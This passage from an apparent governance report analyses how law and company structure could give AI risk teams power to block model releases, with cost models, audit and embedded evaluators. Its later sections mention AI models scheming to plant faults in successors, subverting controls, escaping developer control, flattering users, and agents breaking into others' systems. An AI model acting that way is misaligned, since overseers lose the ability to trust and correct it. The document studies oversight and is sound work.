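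Commitment 8 of that chapter concerns internal risk teams most directly. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people adequate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture. The resources include staff, money, access to information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such rule to rely on when it struggled to get the computing power it had been promised.

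The code then describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient.

- A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, oversees the company's handling of systemic risk.
- The executives who run the risky activities, such as the head of research or the head of product, own the risks.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their work. This person must not also run research or product development.
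- An internal audit function, or something equivalent, checks the whole process, with outside help where appropriate.

This is close to the three lines model. It requires a separate executive more clearly than a separate team, though that executive would need staff. The chief risk officer is separate only from the product side, because both that officer and the head of product can report to the chief executive, who may prefer to launch the product.

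The code also makes the head of product, or someone in a similar position, the risk owner. This is sensible because people who create a risk should not be able to leave it to a safety department. But it means that the risk is managed by an executive with a launch date to meet. The chief risk officer, who is more independent, monitors the risk, but the code doesn't give that officer a veto.

Commitment 4 of the chapter partly makes up for this. It allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory has to take measures that can include withholding the model, restricting it or withdrawing it from the market. A risk team can cite this rule against a launch, as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can cite the company's High threshold. But each signatory writes its own criteria for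 acceptable risk and judges whether it has met them, so the team still has to convince others inside the company.

The legal duties behind the code have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million, enough to matter even when weighing a $300 million launch. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

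However, a chief executive who overrules the chief risk officer doesn't necessarily break any of these rules. The Commission would have to show that the company had assessed the risk badly or ignored its own criteria. To do that, it would need to learn of the disagreement. The code helps somewhat, because it asks signatories to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act.

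### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly regulates what companies publish. It places the most duties on developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and which internal governance practices ensure that the company follows the framework.

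SB 53 lets each company choose its own internal governance practices. It doesn't require a company to have a separate risk team, make that team independent, or give it a say in releases. A company could comply by writing that its chief executive reviews the test results and decides whether to release.

Because a company must follow its own framework, it can make a promise to its staff legally binding by writing it into the framework. Suppose a framework required the head of safety's signature before every release. A chief executive who launched without it would break California law, and the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty is small compared with the revenue from a flagship model, although a public case would also hurt the company's reputation. The company could remove the signature rule before the launch, as long as it published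 the change and a justification within 30 days.

Under SB 53, a company that gives its risk team a firm right in writing takes on legal exposure that a company with a vague framework avoids. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were already vague before the law took effect, and companies now have another reason to keep them vague.

SB 53 does more to protect the members of a risk team than to expand the team's powers. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not forbid or punish these employees' disclosure of information that they reasonably believe shows a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly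 updates, and share reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That standard is hard to meet, so it might make a manager hesitate to dismiss a difficult safety researcher.

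The protection depends on whom the employee tells. It covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists. Even if Tomek Korbak's account of the dismissals at OpenAI is accurate, messages to the evaluator METR would not obviously fall under SB 53, though other employment laws might apply. The danger reported must also be severe, so a researcher's complaint that a chatbot flatters its users would rarely qualify.

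New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. The Act still requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their internal governance. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The Act has no whistleblower section, so staff depend on New York's general labour law.

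California's legislature had passed a similar ban in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Neither ban would have given a risk team formal power to block a launch. But a team that believed a launch was unreasonably dangerous could have told the chief executive that it was illegal, and product teams tend to listen to that argument more than any other.

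Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 315 guarantees the auditor's independence, not the risk team's, and how much an audit helps the team depends on what the company has promised. If a company's rules require the head of safety to approve each model, an auditor can report a missing approval. But an auditor can only confirm that leadership considered the team's advice if the rules require nothing more. An annual audit may also come many months after a launch.

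### The data protection officer

Since 2018, Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, and it protects the officer's role as an internal critic. These organisations include public authorities and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer advises the organisation on privacy law, checks whether it complies, and deals with the regulator.

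Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the officer properly and in good time in every matter that concerns personal data, and to provide the resources and access needed for the officer's tasks. The organisation may not instruct the officer on how to carry out those tasks, or dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. No comparable rule in the AI Act, the state laws or the accord protects a head of AI safety.

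The data protection officer has no veto. Suppose the company building a browsing assistant wants to let it read users' saved passwords. The company must first assess the impact on privacy and seek the officer's advice. If the officer advises against the feature, the company can launch it anyway, though Europe's privacy regulators recommend that it record its reasons for rejecting the advice. If the company's own assessment finds that a high risk would remain despite its mitigations, it must consult the regulator before going ahead, and the regulator can prohibit the use of the data. A well-argued objection from the officer makes it harder for the company to record the remaining risk as low.

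The officer lacks a veto partly because the officer must be independent. Article 38 forbids giving the officer other duties that create a conflict of interest. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German company X-FAB Dresden, that such a conflict can exist if the officer also decides why and how the organisation uses personal data. The officer would then have to check decisions they had helped to make. A veto is narrower than a general power to decide, but a safety officer who signs every release would similarly have to review a launch they had approved if the model later caused harm.

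An organisation can still dismiss the officer for reasons unrelated to the job, and an officer who suspects a pretext has to prove it. Some countries add to the EU rule. Germany, for instance, generally allows dismissal only for a serious cause. By contrast, US law lets drug manufacturers' quality units reject a product but doesn't specifically protect the head of the unit from dismissal.

| Instrument | Must a risk team exist? | Must it be independent? | Must it be able to stop a release? | Is it binding? |
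|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes | No, but the auditor and board committee must be | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Someone must monitor risk; the preferred arrangement names an executive | In that arrangement, from research and product development | No, but the company must hold back a model if it finds the risk unacceptable | The code is voluntary; the AI Act behind it is law |
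| California, SB 53 | Not expressly | No | Only if the company's own framework provides for it | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not expressly | No | No | From January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Unclear | Unclear for the team; the auditor must be | Unclear | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 38 | One officer, at many organisations | Yes | No | Yes |

### Should the law prescribe structure or results?

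Lawmakers who want more than this could write a risk team's position and powers into law, or they could make companies liable for the harm they cause and let them choose how to organise themselves.

Laws that prescribe a risk team's structure have the advantage that a regulator can check compliance before anything goes wrong. An inspector can find out in an afternoon whether a product chief can dismiss the head of safety. But it may become clear only after an accident whether a model was safe enough, when compensation comes too late and may exceed what the company can pay. A chief executive also can't take away rights that the law gives the team.

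The best argument against such requirements is that the risk officers and committees the Dodd-Frank Act required at banks had no visible effect on risk. A company can fill any compulsory post with someone who rarely objects. Executives may find the post convenient, because after an accident they can point to the officer's signature. American bank regulators moved away from prescribing structure in their April 2026 guidance. A detailed rule could also suit a company of Google's size but make little sense for a start-up with sixty employees.

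Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a rule about conduct that some American senators have been considering. It would let the commerce secretary ask AI developers for proof that they are meeting a duty of care, meaning that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wants legal liability as well as regulation. He argues, as quoted by Duball, that developers now make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the American people.

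Liability law could strengthen risk teams even if it doesn't mention them, because it gives chief executives a financial reason to consider harm to outsiders. OpenAI already faces a class action under a Californian computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in. The case concerns what the company's agents did to other people's systems, regardless of how OpenAI organizes its safety staff.

Nobody yet knows how courts will treat liability claims. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If lawyers can't estimate what a launch would cost in court, a risk team can't easily tell the chief executive. Liability also works poorly when many people each suffer a small harm. If a biased hiring tool marks down a job applicant, the applicant may never find out, and may have lost too little to sue.

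Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that would let the government block a model in extreme cases. Merchant's *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* quotes Politico's account of the bill. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from causes such as a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Merchant calls the bill "a bad joke" and objects to AI companies writing their own laws. The threshold is so high that few disputes between risk teams and product teams would come near it, and in those that did, officials would need the risk team's evidence to show that the danger was imminent.

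In practice, a duty of care would probably raise questions about a company's internal structure. A commerce secretary who asked for proof of reasonable steps would want to know who had tested the model, what they had advised, and why the company had launched it against their advice. An executive who expects these questions has a reason to take objections seriously, even from a team with no formal power. But the executive also has a reason to want no written record of them, so the duty would work much better if companies had to record their risk teams' advice.

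## Which arrangements would give a risk team real power over releases, and at what cost?

The most direct arrangement is to require the risk team's approval for every release and let only one named executive override a refusal, in writing. The company also needs to set thresholds before testing, have the team report to someone outside the product chain, and give it access to the models it judges. The main drawback is that this would delay some launches that were safe anyway. A veto may hurt the company even when everyone else gains far more than the company loses, so there is good reason to doubt that companies will adopt the strongest version voluntarily.

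No AI company is known to have tried all of these arrangements together, so the case for combining them rests mostly on reasoning and on the experience of other industries.

### No release without sign-off

A risk team that only advises has to persuade someone to stop a launch, and if nobody decides, the product ships. Under a sign-off rule, engineers can't publish a model without the risk team's approval, so the product manager has to go to the team and has a reason to do so early. The rule addresses a common complaint in the interview studies, that product teams agreed a flaw was real but launched anyway.

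An example with invented numbers illustrates the cost. A company makes 40 launches a year, and 4 of them have a serious flaw. Its risk team catches 80% of the flaws, so it rightly objects to 3.2 launches in an average year. It also wrongly objects to 10% of the 36 sound launches, or 3.6. Delaying a sound launch costs $10 million.

| | Advice, followed 30% of the time | Veto, always obeyed | Difference |
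|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed before launch | 0.96 | 3.2 | 2.24 |
| Sound launches delayed | 1.08 | 3.6 | 2.52 |
| Cost of those delays | $10.8 million | $36 million | $25.2 million |

The veto fixes 2.24 more flaws and adds $25.2 million in delay costs, so it saves money if an unfixed flaw costs more than $11.25 million ($25.2 million / 2.24).

The 30% affects how much the veto changes, but not the break-even point, because the company in the example follows good and bad advice equally often. Executives may be better at telling them apart. If they already act on half of the correct warnings and only a tenth of the mistaken ones, the veto fixes 1.6 more flaws and adds $32.4 million in delays, so it pays off only if a flaw costs more than $20.25 million. People who would rather leave the decision with executives implicitly assume that executives can make this distinction. The interviews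 by Ahlawat and colleagues offer little support for that assumption, since product teams there tended to accept advice where they had least to lose.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of delaying the flawed launches. Counting that cost in full would add $10 million to the break-even point, but a company usually has to repair a serious flaw eventually.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Under a sign-off rule, even launches that the team will approve have to wait for approval. If the wait costs an average of $1 million per launch, it adds $40 million a year and raises the break-even point to about $29 million. A deadline for the team helps, but if the product launches automatically when the team misses it, product managers gain by overloading the reviewers. It would be safer to send the case to the executive who can override the team, so that somebody still has to decide.

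The consultancy Bain recommends fast-track approval for small changes, along with short training to help product managers recognise which uses need a formal review. This reduces the reviewers' workload but, as with Meta's automated reviews, a lot depends on who decides that a change is small.

Over-caution is harder to fix with procedure, because people will blame the team if a product it approved causes an accident but will seldom blame it for delaying a good one. Suppose the team has a veto and catches 90% of flaws but objects to 30% of sound launches. It then fixes 3.6 flaws and delays 10.8 sound launches, at a cost of $108 million. Compared with the more relaxed veto, the company pays $72 million more to fix an extra 0.4 of a flaw, or $180 million per flaw. That may be worth paying if the flaw could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it makes a chatbot rude. A company would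 therefore want to record the team's mistaken objections as well as the flaws it missed. Most companies would find this easier if every objection had to name a specific fault that engineers could look for.

### Why a company would refuse the veto

Suppose each flaw does $50 million of damage. The veto then prevents $112 million of damage a year and costs $25.2 million in delays. Even if customers lose another $10 million each time a sound product is late, the total cost is about $50 million, less than half of the benefit.

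But suppose the company bears only 10% of the damage, or $5 million per flaw, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers. The veto then saves the company $11.2 million a year and costs it $25.2 million, a net loss of $14 million. The company would need to bear at least 22.5% of the harm for the veto to break even. A chief executive could therefore turn it down without being callous, simply by counting only the costs that appear in the company's accounts.

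Two things widen the gap at frontier AI companies. When a company launches late, competitors gain some of the revenue it loses, so the delay costs the company more than it costs society. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so if its model contributed to a catastrophe that cost hundreds of billions of dollars, it might go bankrupt but would bear only a fraction of the harm. The company's share of the harm tends to fall as the possible harm grows, so its interest in the veto, relative to everyone else's, is weakest for the risks that safety frameworks were written to cover.

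Fines and liability make a company pay for more of the harm its products cause. They also make it more likely to keep a veto it has voluntarily given its risk team, because it has its own reasons to want flaws found.

### Overrides in writing

A chief executive who gives a risk team its authority can normally take it back, so a veto that executives always obey is unrealistic. Requiring written overrides still lets executives overrule the team, but it makes each override visible. One named executive, usually the chief executive, signs a statement of what the risk team found and why the launch should go ahead. The team adds its own account, and the board receives both before the launch.

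The rule stops a vice-president from overruling the team in a meeting without a record. It also stops a manager from changing "do not launch" to "needs further attention" before it reaches the executive, because the executive has to sign under the team's own words. If the chief executive overrides a quarter of the objections in the example at random, the team still gets 2.4 flaws fixed a year, compared with 0.96 when it only advises.

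The drawbacks are partly legal, because a signed statement that the company knew about a flaw would be very useful to anyone who later sued it. Executives who worry about this may press the team to withdraw an objection before it becomes formal. The board would then see a year without overrides and conclude that everyone had agreed. Someone has to check whether that is true, and internal audit could help.

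Schuett argues for internal audit at frontier AI companies on the grounds that directors know little. Most work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks. Auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether the company follows its safety framework in earnest or only as a formality. Schuett expects some compliance to be a formality, because a pause is so expensive that the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that their safeguards are adequate.

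Internal auditors could also ask why the company doesn't test for certain capabilities, and sit in when staff discuss worrying results, in case the people who built the model play down those results. Schuett also suggests auditors as a contact for whistleblowers. If a research lead threatened to fire an engineer, the engineer could go to someone outside management without taking secrets out of the company.

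An internal audit can't stop a launch by itself. The auditors report to the board, and the board has to act. An audit can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an internal audit would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. Schuett counters that rushing is expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

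Schuett's only comment on capture is that senior management often finds "informal ways to exercise influence" over auditors who are independent on paper. The practical obstacles listed elsewhere in the article suggest what these might be. Managers in a hurry to release a model can press the auditors to rush, and the heads of research and product can withhold their support. Few people understand both AI and auditing, so an auditor may have to rely on the engineers being audited to explain what their tests mean. Schuett proposes adding outside checks, such as external auditors and independent red teams.

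### Thresholds before results

A company that sets a threshold after seeing the results can always set it just above them. Even a threshold written earlier may be vague enough to argue about, as in the dispute over whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. If the numbers are exact and the company can't change them for the model under test, the risk team no longer has to win an argument in launch week, because the score it reports determines whether the model can be released.

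Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of this work before the final training run begins, because strong security takes a long time to build and there is less pressure when the launch is still far off. Developers can use "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, to estimate which thresholds a new model will cross. They then have to test the model to confirm these estimates.

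One of their examples, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the company must secure it to a specified level, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the company can't reach that level, it pauses development until it can.

A rule like this also protects product teams, since an over-cautious risk team can't make the standard stricter just because it feels uneasy. Choosing the numbers is difficult. In aviation, the regulator set the limit at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set such limits for AI too, but for now each company chooses its own. They also acknowledge that it remains hard to connect a test score to an amount of real damage.

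Thresholds don't help with a flaw nobody thought to measure. OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users didn't measure sycophancy, so thresholds based on those tests would not have stopped the release. A risk team therefore needs the right to object on other grounds, perhaps with a requirement to show evidence within a week or two.

### Who still feels responsible?

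Product managers may stop worrying about safety if another team has to approve releases. Some of the people Smith and colleagues interviewed already assumed that specialists had dealt with the ethical issues, and that team's approval would make the assumption more natural.

The example gives a rough idea of how bad this would have to get. With advice alone, about 3 of the 4 flaws reach users. With a veto, the team misses a fifth of the flaws, so product teams would have to produce about 15 flawed launches, nearly four times as many, before 3 got through. This assumes the team still catches 80% when it has far more to catch. It probably wouldn't, but the number of flawed launches could still rise a fair amount before the veto did more harm than good.

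Campos and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the people who decide from the people who challenge them. Senior managers own the risks and make the decisions. A chief risk officer, supported by a central risk team, runs the process and questions the managers' reasoning but owns no risks and makes no decisions. A register records who owns each risk, how large it is before and after mitigation, and what the owner plans to do about it.

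That keeps responsibility with the managers who create the risk, and it spares the risk officer from later having to judge a launch they approved. It also leaves the risk officer without a veto. To stop a release, the framework relies on thresholds, decision rules that managers must follow, and board oversight. That may be enough where a threshold applies, but the chief risk officer can only advise on a flaw that no threshold covers.

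A company could require two signatures for a release. The product head signs as risk owner to accept the residual risk, and the risk team signs to confirm that it has no unresolved objection. The product head then can't claim that the risk team took over responsibility for the risk.

Shared targets address the same problem through pay. If part of a product manager's bonus depends on how many serious findings the product team fixes on time, the manager has a reason to talk to the red team early. A target based on the number of reported incidents would reward managers for not hearing about them. The success rate of attacks by an outside red team is harder to improve by ignoring problems.

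Product managers should share safety targets so that they have a reason to fix safety problems, but safety engineers should not share launch targets, because that would give them a reason to stay quiet about them.

Bain argues that risk staff whose only job is final approval have little incentive to help and tend to play safe, so it suggests giving each product team a "risk partner" from the design stage. One bank that put risk specialists into its product teams delivered faster, with fewer handoffs. Bain advises companies that want to adopt AI quickly, and the bank's results measure speed, not safety. But early involvement would also help a risk team that has a veto, as long as someone outside the product group still decides the risk partner's pay.

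### Money, access and engineers

A manager who can't overrule the risk team may still be able to replace its head. To prevent this, nobody responsible for the product should decide the head's appointment, pay or removal. A board committee could approve the appointment and pay, and would have to agree to any dismissal. The bank evidence suggests that standing and pay matter more than the title, so the committee should probably look at the team's budget too. Dismissals of more junior researchers also need outside review.

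The drawback of a long fixed term is that it makes a poor head of safety harder to remove. It would protect someone who is merely difficult as much as a stubborn expert. It also wouldn't stop the committee from appointing someone agreeable in the first place.

A company can give its risk team a written right to access the model before launch. From an agreed date, the team gets the same version that users will get, along with its documentation and monitoring records, so it doesn't have to scrape the product from outside, as one applied scientist did. Wider access increases the security risk, because more people can leak or misuse a dangerous model.

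If better access lets the risk team catch 90% of flaws instead of 80%, without more false alarms, the veto in the example pays for itself once a flaw costs $10 million instead of $11.25 million. The improvement is modest because most of the veto's cost comes from false alarms.

Giving the team its own engineers may be worth more, because the team could then hand over a filter or monitor that is ready to use. If this halves the cost of a delay to $5 million, the break-even point also halves, to about $5.6 million. Accepting the team's objections would then cost less, which would help the team even without a veto.

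Giving a risk team its own engineers adds salaries and creates a conflict of interest. A team that builds a filter may be slow to admit that the filter doesn't work, so somebody else should test it. The product team also has to maintain code that it didn't write.

### Work that goes round the review

If only a "release" needs a signature, people will start calling things previews, experiments or minor updates. Those labels may be honest, since companies do run many small trials. But Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India went ahead without the joint board's approval, and OpenAI's flattering update was a change to an existing product. If half of the flawed launches in the example avoid review, the veto fixes 1.6 flaws a year instead of 3.2, while the company's records still show full compliance.

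It helps to require approval based on what a change does, such as letting a model take new actions or reach new users, and to let the risk team settle doubtful cases. This adds reviews and lengthens the queue, but a company can reduce both by checking a random sample of the small changes instead of all of them.

The largest gap in a release veto is that it doesn't cover a model kept for the company's own researchers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes two bodies to close this gap. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a model before anyone inside the company could use it, restrict access where necessary, and write a report. A separate Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would then decide whether the company may use the model and, if so, who could use it and for what purposes.

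The team would look especially for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model doing AI research could plant faults in its successors while appearing safe. Possible restrictions include a limit on how much critical code a model may write by itself. The board could review how staff use the model every day, audit their permissions and ask outside experts for help.

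Of the published designs, this one gives the reviewers the most authority, because the board makes the final decision. Stix and colleagues prefer outside experts to employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest, and they suggest that officials from government agencies could sit on the board once models become a national security concern. The division of labour is also sensible, since staff who know the model test it and people who don't depend on its success make the decision.

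Companies have strong reasons to resist it. Stix and colleagues expect internal use to become extremely valuable, because a company whose models speed up its own research can pull further ahead of its competitors. Every week the board took would reduce that lead. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies something in return for cooperation, such as better security or access to energy.

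They also warn that an external board is only as strong as its protection from being disbanded or overruled. They cite OpenAI's earlier board, which used its formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023 but couldn't make the decision last. Schuett recalls that some of its members then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry.

### Evaluators inside the building

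Since autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can't stop a release, but they can see what risk teams see, and their careers don't depend on the company's managers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, so it has relevant experience but also an interest in the idea being adopted.

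Anthropic was the first company to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

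Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

The redactions can still be large. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on eleven weeks at the company and about fifteen interviews. It estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers have to take much of the conclusion on trust. In *Frontier Risk Report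 (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier exercise with four companies, METR said it knew of no redacted information important to its conclusions beyond the cases noted in the report. The speed of a company's research may be a more sensitive subject than the risks from its agents.

METR's access was still useful. In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research noticeably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR said that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, and an employee who did so publicly would have risked their job.

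Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and isn't independent by the standards that apply to accountants, since it acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. This last objection is the most serious. METR's authority can be revoked, like a risk team's delegated veto, but METR can embarrass Anthropic by going public if the company ends the arrangement.

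OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names four assessors, each with a defined task: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

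Altman promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

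The terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo Research limit what outsiders can learn about a risk team's influence. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

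Suppose a safety researcher tells an evaluator that an executive overruled the team's advice against a launch. If the executive did so in a meeting and nobody wrote it down, the evaluator probably can't publish the account without OpenAI's agreement. If a signed override were on file, the evaluator could use it to establish what happened. OpenAI might still ask for redactions, but the evaluator could explain how they affected the report.

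Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. Internal risk teams have had the same problem for years. A company could give the findings more influence by requiring the board to hear from the evaluators before any override takes effect. This would add days to a launch only if it was disputed.
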